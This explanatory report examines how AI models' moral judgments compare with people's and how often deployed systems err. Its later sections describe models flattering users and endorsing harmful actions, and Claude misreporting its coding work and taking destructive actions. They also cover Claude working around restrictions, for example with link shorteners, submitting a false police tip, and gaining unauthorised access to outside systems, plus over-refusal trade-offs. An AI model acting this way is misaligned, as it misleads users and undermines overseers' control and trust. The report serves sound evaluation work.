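If a model is meant to report what people think, researchers should compare its whole distribution of answers with the human one. A common measure is total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the model and human shares for each answer and halves the sum. For the model that always answers "wrong", the distance is (|1.0 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) / 2 = 0.30, the 30 points from the opening example. A model that reports a 70/30 split has a distance of zero.

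How closely a model appears to match human judgment depends partly on how researchers question it. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with 727 Americans' ratings of 144 moral scenarios and with survey answers about family and gender roles from 32 countries. Many earlier studies asked a model the same question repeatedly and treated its answers as a sample of opinion, which tends to produce too little variety. Dillion and colleagues came closer to the spread of human answers by asking models directly what share of people would choose each answer. A model that gives the same verdict every time may still hold usable information about how far people disagree.

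A model can match the distribution of human answers and still be a poor judge. If 70% of people call an act wrong and 30% don't, a model that answered "wrong" at random 70% of the time would match them, yet two of its answers to the same question would conflict 42% of the time. On a clear case that 2% of people answer wrongly, a model that matched the distribution would also answer wrongly 2% of the time. Comparing distributions suits a system that forecasts public opinion, but error rates on clear cases are more informative for one that advises or decides.

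### Estimating each rater's reliability

The comparisons so far weight every annotator equally. Skorski and Landowska instead gave more weight to reliable annotators. Their method estimates how often each annotator misses moral content and how often each reports it when it is absent, by finding the rates and labels that together best explain all the annotations. The probability that a text contains moral content is proportional to how common such content is, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if the text did contain it.

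For example, suppose 30% of texts contain moral content, and each of three annotators misses half of them but wrongly flags only 5% of the other texts. One annotator flags a text and the other two do not.

- If the text has moral content, this pattern has a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375.
- If it has none, the weight is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0316.

The text therefore has a 54% chance of containing moral content, even though a majority vote would classify it as having none. A flag from someone who rarely raises false alarms is stronger evidence than the lack of a flag from people who often miss moral content.

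Skorski and Landowska applied this method to about 250,000 annotations that nearly 700 people had made of more than 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. The annotators had marked whether each text expressed any of five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, three leading models of 2025. They ranked models and people by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of moral texts correctly flagged and the share of other texts correctly left unflagged.

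The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators, largely because they missed much less moral content than people did. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts where AI had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the AI in most cases. But DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked at only the 14th percentile at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, though the comparison group there was just six trained coders.

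The study's design may have helped the models a little. Skorski and Landowska added each AI to the analysis as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine the labels it was scored against. The news passages averaged only 1.3 human annotations each, so the AI's answer was often one of only two. The problem is smaller for the tweets and Reddit comments, which had three or four human annotations each. The method also usually assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it can treat an error that many of them share as the correct label.

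Most importantly, the task was to detect moral content in text, not to decide what is right. Correctly labeling "respect your elders" as an appeal to authority doesn't show that a model can determine when someone should defy their elders.

### Which humans?

Whether a model appears to match or beat humans depends on which humans it is compared with. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and 165 crowd workers classify texts from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, classified the same texts under the same written instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less, so the same model could look equal to humans when compared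 with the students and better when compared with the crowd workers.

Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by choosing weak annotators. They want every study to report who the annotators were, what training they had and how well they agreed. Studies also need to match the information available to humans and models. Nakamura and colleagues did this by not letting themselves discuss hard texts or look anything up. This allows a clean comparison of readers, but people who make moral decisions at work can often consult colleagues and ask for missing facts.

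The fairest baseline is the people the system would replace or advise, working with the time and information they normally have. Participants in the kidney survey made some of their choices in about ten seconds, and no patient's life depended on those choices. Outperforming them would be little evidence that a model could replace a hospital committee that reads a full file and is accountable for the outcome. For a chatbot that someone consults instead of a friend, the fairest baseline may well be an ordinary person with ten minutes to spare.

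A pooled baseline can also hide the views of smaller groups. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset of judgments about whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### How many cases are enough?

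A small study may find no significant difference between a model and people only because it had too few cases to detect one, so this result does not show that the model is as good. A non-inferiority test instead starts by assuming that the model is worse than people by more than a stated margin, and the model passes only if the data make that assumption implausible.

Suppose people make 4 errors in 100 cases and a model makes 4 in another 100. The observed rates are equal, but with so few cases the model's true error rate could be about 4.6 percentage points higher than people's, at the usual 95% confidence level, so it might be making twice as many errors. If each makes 400 errors in 10,000 cases, that possible gap falls to about 0.46 points, and the model would pass a test that allows its error rate to be up to one point higher than people's.

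The tests by Calderon's and Omar's teams are non-inferiority tests that need only about 100 items because they test for large differences. In one set of simulations by Omar and colleagues, a 100-item test passed 88% of the models that were better than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. But the simulated annotators and models gave random answers on 10–50% of items, and 100 items are far too few to measure a serious error that happens once in a thousand cases.

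If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. This rule shows how much testing is needed when errors are rare. It follows from the probability that a system with a true error rate of p makes no errors in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

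| Cases tested, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or about 47,000 if there is one error. Showing the same for a person takes as many cases. At a minute per case, one person would need 500 hours to judge 30,000 cases, so a human baseline this precise would have to pool many people's answers and could not show how reliable any one person is.

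Errors in the answer key become a serious problem at this scale. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a flawless model would appear to make 1,500 errors in 30,000 cases, and someone would have to recheck all 1,500. Rechecking only the apparent errors would also miss cases where an imperfect model makes the same mistake as the key.

The test cases must also be independent and typical of those the system will handle in use. Rewording 100 stories 300 times each yields 30,000 prompts, but a model that handles a story correctly will probably handle most of its rewordings too. Those prompts may then provide little more evidence than 100 cases, which would support an upper bound on the error rate no lower than 3%.

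## How do AI models do on moral cases that people have also judged?

Most studies that give people and AI models the same moral cases use between a dozen and a couple of thousand cases, which is enough to compare common mistakes but too few to compare rare ones. The results depend on which kind of mistake the cases can reveal. They also go out of date quickly, and most direct comparisons with people used models from 2025 or earlier.

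### Clear and contested cases

On short, simple questions, the leading models of late 2025 agreed with a human majority about as often as people agreed with one another. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three annotators answered each of 500 questions selected from the ETHICS benchmark, such as whether someone had a reasonable excuse for not walking the dog. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the majority's answer to 88–89% of them. On average, a pair of annotators gave the same answer 88% of the time.

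Each question had two possible answers, so the annotators' figure implies that all three agreed on about 82% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. The models disagreed with the majority on only 11–12%. That is few enough that every disagreement could have been on a split question, where siding with the minority isn't an error, but at least one was not. In that question, a man who had sold a customer a nice truck thought he deserved the customer's recommendation. All three annotators found this reasonable, and the three leading models did not. If that counts as an error, it is a mild one, and a fourth annotator might have agreed with the models. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, so some of the questions may have been in the models' training data.

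Models are much worse at reflecting disagreement. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas posted in late 2024 on the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from other users, an average of 32 per dilemma. To stop the models from relying on memorised posts, the researchers had an AI retell each story in neutral language and kept only the 7% of stories that it never recognised as forum material. They then asked ten models from 2024–25 to judge each dilemma as many times as people had.

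Russo and colleagues measured the gap between the share of people and the share of a model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable. The gap averaged 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. It was smallest, at 0.22, for a "council" that pooled answers from several models. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. When people split 50/50, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Russo and colleagues add that the favoured verdict was usually "acceptable".

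These gaps measure how poorly a model's answers would serve as an opinion poll, not how often the model is wrong. The Reddit comments are themselves a rough poll, because users choose which posts to comment on. The models came much closer to people where at least 90% of commenters agreed, but the match was probably still imperfect. The researchers sorted the dilemmas by level of agreement into five groups of nearly equal size. If the GPT models' gap shrank steadily from 0.34 in the group with the least agreement and averaged 0.25 overall, it would still be about 0.16 in the group with the most agreement.

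A model's verdict on a new case is therefore more likely to reflect what people think when people agree about the case. If a case divides people, the model tends to give the same side's verdict however often someone asks.

Models also differ from people in how strongly they judge, and a high correlation between their ratings can hide this. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts that in 2023 Dillion and other researchers compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95. Matthew Grizzard's team later had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared their average ratings with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (2022) and GPT-4o (2024). The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State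 University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

Both findings can be true because a model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's and still be more extreme. Suppose people rate four acts 3, 4, 6 and 7 out of 10, and a model rates them 1, 3, 7 and 9. The correlation is 1, but each of the model's ratings differs from people's by one or two points.

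Grizzard's team also found that one model used only 9 different scores for the 60 situations and the other only 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. Some of that gap is expected, because the human ratings are averages over many people and can fall anywhere on the scale, while a single rating tends to be a round number. It matters more that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

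GPT-4 exaggerated in a similar way when it chose whom a driverless car should spare. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested versions of the model from March 2023 to January 2024 on the kind of crash scenario that the Moral Machine had put to the public. They measured each preference as a difference in the probability of being spared.

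| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Those obeying the law over those breaking it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit people over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Except on fitness, GPT-4's choices showed the same preferences as people's, but more strongly. For example, the public's mild preference for sparing women was strong in GPT-4's choices. If a system like this made real decisions, it could turn a weak tendency that many people would reject on reflection into something close to a policy.

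### The same case in different words

People seldom change their moral verdict when a question is phrased the opposite way, but the language models of 2024 often did. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in studies published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports comparison groups of 285 people who answered 22 dilemmas, and of 474 and 491 people in two follow-up studies of wording.

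The models had a strong omission bias, meaning that they favoured doing nothing. One question was about a job you hate but that helps many people. On such questions, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required acting or carrying on. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99% of the time when it didn't. Someone who asked "Do you quit?" could get quite different advice from someone who asked "Do you stay?"

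The models also leaned towards answering "no". On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, reversing the question's wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. If the two wordings are true opposites, at least half of each shift must be error, so the minimum error rate is about 2% for people, 5% for the model whose answers shifted least and 17% for the model whose answers shifted most.

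However, according to 404 Media, these questions asked whether someone was wrong to do something, and then whether they would have been wrong not to do it. A consistent person can answer "no" to both, because both choices may be acceptable, so the minimums are probably too high. The comparison with people is more reliable, because they answered the same pairs of questions and their answers changed much less.

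The biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final study that compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version without that training or in a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

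Omission bias persists in some models and has nearly vanished in others. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenario. In the first version of one scenario, a friend is waiting for your instruction to put down a badly injured deer. In the second, he is about to do it unless you stop him. Answering "no" both times means the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. The researchers gave 218 such pairs to eight models, mostly small or from 2024.

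| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

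In each family, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini had the least, but it often made the opposite error, recommending action both times, so Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent overall.

Answering "no" both times may not be a mistake. Many people think that causing a death is worse than allowing one, and someone who thinks so could refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to overrule a friend who had decided on it. The rates also depend on which scenarios are used. Lee and colleagues kept only those on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. The eight models averaged about 30% omission bias on these scenarios and 12% on the ones left out. No people took the test, so we can't tell from it whether the models did worse than people would.

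Some models from 2026 have subtler versions of the same problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Each option in a yes-or-no question has a verdict, a word and a position on the page, and any of these can bias a model's answer. Huang varied them separately.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had the largest overall bias with its reasoning switched off. It endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no", although this estimate is based on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned. About 70 points of that gap came from favouring the word "no", and the rest came from favouring the option printed last.

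GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, would have passed the same test, with a shift of only 8 points. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced their order, Luna showed a different bias. With no reasoning, it leaned 42 points towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing. More reasoning cut this to 22 points. Claude Opus 5, at its maximum reasoning setting, had only small biases of any kind.

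Huang also had the models rate each course of action on a graded scale. The wording hardly affected a model's answers when its ratings clearly favoured one course, and affected them most when the ratings were nearly equal. This helps predict errors, because a model that gives conflicting answers to two opposite wordings of a new case is probably close to indifferent, and its verdict deserves less weight.

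The answer format causes some of the trouble. When models stated their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the answers committed to one course of action, and these decisions largely agreed with the graded ratings. That is more reassuring for somebody who describes a problem to a chatbot than for a company whose software asks a model for just a "yes" or "no". The models gave over a million answers, but to only 20 dilemmas, and other cases might be easier or harder.

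Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found the same contrast between hard and easy cases in older models. They repeated Takemoto's experiment, which gave driverless-car crash scenarios to models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' choices, often reversing them. The models stayed accurate across the different prompts when the scenario contained no real dilemma.

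Takemoto's method also spread the victims' features unevenly between the two labels, so a model that merely chose one label more often could appear to have a moral preference. Some apparent preferences disappeared once Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, which is a reason to treat the GPT-4 figures above with some caution.

Rewording clear cases can also cause errors, especially when someone chooses the wording to cause them. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics and safety*, got GPT-3 to beat the average human annotator on everyday questions from ETHICS. They then found that small changes in wording that barely altered the meaning could make it misclassify harmless acts as wrong and vice versa.

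People made more errors than GPT-3 on average, but for different reasons. *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, a summary by Imbue, the company that ran the study, attributes many of people's errors to misreading the scenario or clicking the wrong button. Some people also defended a wrong answer with a plainly bad argument. These differences matter for predicting errors, because a second look would catch many misclicks, while a model misled by a phrase may repeat its mistake whenever the phrase comes up.

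When Albrecht and colleagues later gave the reworded scenarios to GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, it got most of them right. One of its remaining errors, more anatomical than ethical, was to treat an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is, as a safe place to poke someone. The improvement may look larger than it was, because the researchers had written the rewordings to fool GPT-3. Testing a new model fairly requires new scenarios designed to fool it, and comparing it fairly with people also requires some designed to fool people.

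### Noticing what matters

A test story usually contains little besides the facts that bear on the moral question, but a real user's message may also include irrelevant details, such as the weather. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models from 2024 and early 2025 could tell which details were important.

The first experiment used 12 short stories from earlier research. Six models and 22 members of the public read the stories, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. No model did significantly worse than people on any task, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features.

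For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories without morally loaded words and placed the important facts among irrelevant ones. They recruited another 22 members of the public, 586 new judges and 12 moral philosophers. This time three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The table converts the study's scores on that task into the chance that a judge would prefer each answer to the public's, wherever the difference was statistically significant.

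| | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Philosophers | not tested | no significant difference |

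Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighting the features in the new stories. None of the models differed significantly from the public in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion. The models' weakness was therefore in selecting the relevant facts, and any test that provides only those facts could miss it.

The differences are modest, since a judge would still prefer Claude's answer 41% of the time. Part of the change between experiments may also come from better human answers in the second, which would have lowered every model's score because each score is relative to the public's answers. In both experiments, the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each story, so these models might well have beaten a typical member of the public.

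The philosophers did not significantly outperform the public on any task. Kilov and colleagues think this suggests that ordinary people reasoned about as well as professionals on these stories. The judges were also ordinary people, though, and may not have rewarded what philosophers do well. They chose whichever answer seemed better to them, so losing a comparison is weaker evidence of an error than missing a fact that everyone agrees was decisive.

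The study suggests that a model's scores on tidy stories overestimate how well it will handle long, messy accounts of new cases. Newer models may have closed this gap. A developer can check by adding irrelevant details to cases the model already gets right and counting how many it then gets wrong.

### Following the law

Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with 61 American federal judges on one set of cases. GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the judges followed it 52% of the time.

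If the law is the standard, the judges erred 48% of the time and GPT-5 never did. But Posner and Saran warn that some of the judges' departures from the law may have been a proper use of discretion. A judge may be right to depart from a rule when applying it strictly would cause an injustice that its makers did not foresee. So 48% is better read as an upper limit on the judges' error rate. GPT-5's perfect record could likewise include cases in which a good judge would have made an exception.

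The result suggests that a model will apply a clear legal rule as written to a new case. It is a poor guide to how models follow vaguer instructions, such as leading developers' guidelines, which their own models often broke in the SpecEval tests.

### The same verdict for different reasons

None of these tests establishes why a model gave the answer it did. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing appropriate answers, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam performs well on it without being competent, and this lack of competence shows when the questions change.

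In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, annotators and models gave verdicts and, for many of them, also chose a reason from a fixed list. In one question, someone says that he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators chose "irrelevant" as the reason, since a car thief still owes the toll. All the models chose "morally wrong", which describes the theft but has little to do with the toll.

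When judging excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of their reasons), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). Keeping promises was the moral principle that annotators cited most often in these cases (27%). The models cited it much less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

Russo and colleagues found that models drew on a similarly narrow range of values when giving reasons about Reddit dilemmas. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of those the models mentioned, compared with 35% for the ten values that people mentioned most.

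People don't agree much about reasons either. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* measured the overlap between two lists of principles by dividing the number of principles in both lists by the number in at least one. On everyday wrongs, the overlap averaged 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model, so the reasons models gave differed from people's only slightly more than people's differed from each other's. The study had just five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background. Also, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

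Still, the differences suggest where to look for errors that a test of verdicts would miss. Breaking a promise often hurts someone, so a model that attends mainly to harm will usually condemn it, as people do. Their verdicts could differ when a broken promise harms nobody, such as a promise to a dying friend that no one else knows about. Asking several models may not help much, because the leading models' lists of principles overlapped with one another by 0.69 on average, far more than people's did. If one model overlooks the promise, the others may well overlook it too.

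## How often do AI systems in use make ethical mistakes?

The verdicts in those studies had no consequences, but once people rely on a system, its answers can damage a relationship or mislead the police. Often only the developer has a full record of those answers. The error rates that developers published in 2025 and 2026 range from below 1 in 500,000 to more than 1 in 3, largely because developers counted different mistakes and divided by different totals.

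### Advice about people's lives

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives one of the clearest rates for everyday advice. The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, users asked what to do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, then graded these conversations for sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts justify.

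Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, it often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic trains Claude not to do this, so agreeing this way is an error by Anthropic's own standard, even if the other person was in the wrong.

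The same mistakes occur in only about 0.5% of the 639,000 conversations, since most people weren't asking for guidance. The 25% figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to consult Claude about their marriage.

The rate also depends on how users behave. Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. A test that asks only one question would not detect this difference. Anthropic used this finding in training, and Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in a deliberately difficult test of relationship advice.

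Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations. They rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. The most common severe rating, for potential to distort beliefs, applied to fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations, the AI gave definitive verdicts on people it knew only from the user's description, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". The rates are for potential harm because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, though a few users returned to say they regretted sending messages the AI had drafted.

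### Siding with users who were in the wrong

The best-known measurement of this kind of mistake comes from outside the companies that develop the models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

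The sample contains only people the forum condemned, so the result does not mean that models get half of all personal disputes wrong. It also can't be used to measure how often a model condemns someone who did nothing wrong, and a model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. The human rate of siding with the writer is 0% only because of how the researchers chose the posts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they took the top comment as the forum's verdict and allowed the models to answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault. Some of the posts may therefore be contested, and a model had no way to answer that both sides had behaved badly. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

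Cheng and colleagues also collected 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took an explicit position. That figure excludes replies that were neutral or only implied approval, typically more than three-quarters of the total, so explicit endorsements made up only about a tenth of all replies. The researchers also tried various ways of counting the excluded replies, and report that models still endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

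In an experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version. The researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so its criticism may explain some of the difference.

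### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported how an update to GPT-5 changed replies to users in distress. OpenAI wrote guidelines for good and bad replies with the help of mental health professionals, then had an automated grader check the old and new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. It also estimated the change in real use.

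| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that met the guidelines, before the update | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Replies that met the guidelines, after the update | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies on the test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

None of these figures gives the failure rate in real use. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The last row gives only the relative fall. A 65% fall could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

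Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. But they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. If every reply is either acceptable or not, one clinician is wrong whenever two disagree, so the clinicians misjudged at least 11–15% of replies on average, half their disagreement rate. That minimum is higher than the 3–9% failure rates the automated grader found. Some disagreements may instead concern contested cases. Either way, which replies still count as failures depends partly on whose judgment went into the guidelines.

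### Refusals and rule-breaking

Developers publish system cards for most major models, describing how they tested them. The cards usually cover both helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, because reducing one of these errors can increase the other. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off is not inevitable, since Anthropic reported a month later that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

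Deception rates vary widely between models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test in Anthropic's system card in which Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

The rates are far lower in routine monitoring than in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model took destructive actions 18–25% of the time in tests where it continued from a prewritten start. Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its completions and being clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%.

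These figures measure different behaviours and have different denominators. A completion is a single output, and a long task can require many. If each task took 200 completions and each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of breaking a restriction, about 2% of tasks would include a breach. A customer who hands over whole tasks would care more about the rate per task than the rate per completion.

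### Agents on real websites

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or filling in forms. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken without its developers intending them:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
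- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

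*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, Anthropic was unaware of the mistake for most of the delay and warned the police within 19 days of discovering it. Anthropic did not catch the tip in time, but the harm was small because the tip ended up as spam.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its review to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the review, adds that clearer instructions about which actions Claude could take might have prevented some of them. Since real users also give vague instructions, Anthropic relies on training and automated filters as well. It turned off live internet access in all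 its internal evaluations until it could check its safeguards.

Calculating an error rate from a list of cases would also require knowing how many times Claude had the opportunity to make the same mistake. One false tip in every hundred visits to police websites would be much more alarming than one in ten million.

Even when the total number of interactions is known, an error rate can mislead if most of them gave the system no chance to make the error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe, which gives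 a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to attack a real system.

The rate is much higher when the AI has an opportunity to do harm. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic recreated the scenarios behind the incidents, severely harmful actions occurred 82% of the time at first, and about 31–33% of the time with the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The number of errors also depends on how they are counted. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, which Anthropic counted as one incident.

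### Mistakes that go uncounted

Complaints and user ratings are likely to miss many moral errors. Users seldom complain about a reply that flatters them, and the person wronged may never see the conversation, such as a partner whom Claude has called abusive. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Sharma and colleagues found that the conversations they flagged as potentially harmful got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trains a model to raise its ratings could therefore make some of these errors more common.

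Developers can instead search the conversations themselves, but there are far too many for people to read, so most of the graders are AI models. OpenAI points out that even an accurate grader can give a badly wrong error rate when errors are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a serious error, and a grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. In 10 million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 with real errors, along with about 10,000 that have none. Counting every flag as an error would make the error rate look about 11 times as high as it is.

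Rechecking the flagged conversations won't find the errors the grader missed. A model may well miss the same moral considerations when it grades a reply as when it writes one, which is a particular concern when Claude grades Claude. For the guidance study, Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. A search can also leave out relevant transcripts. Anthropic at first missed one of the four security incidents because its initial search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out some in which the model also had internet access.

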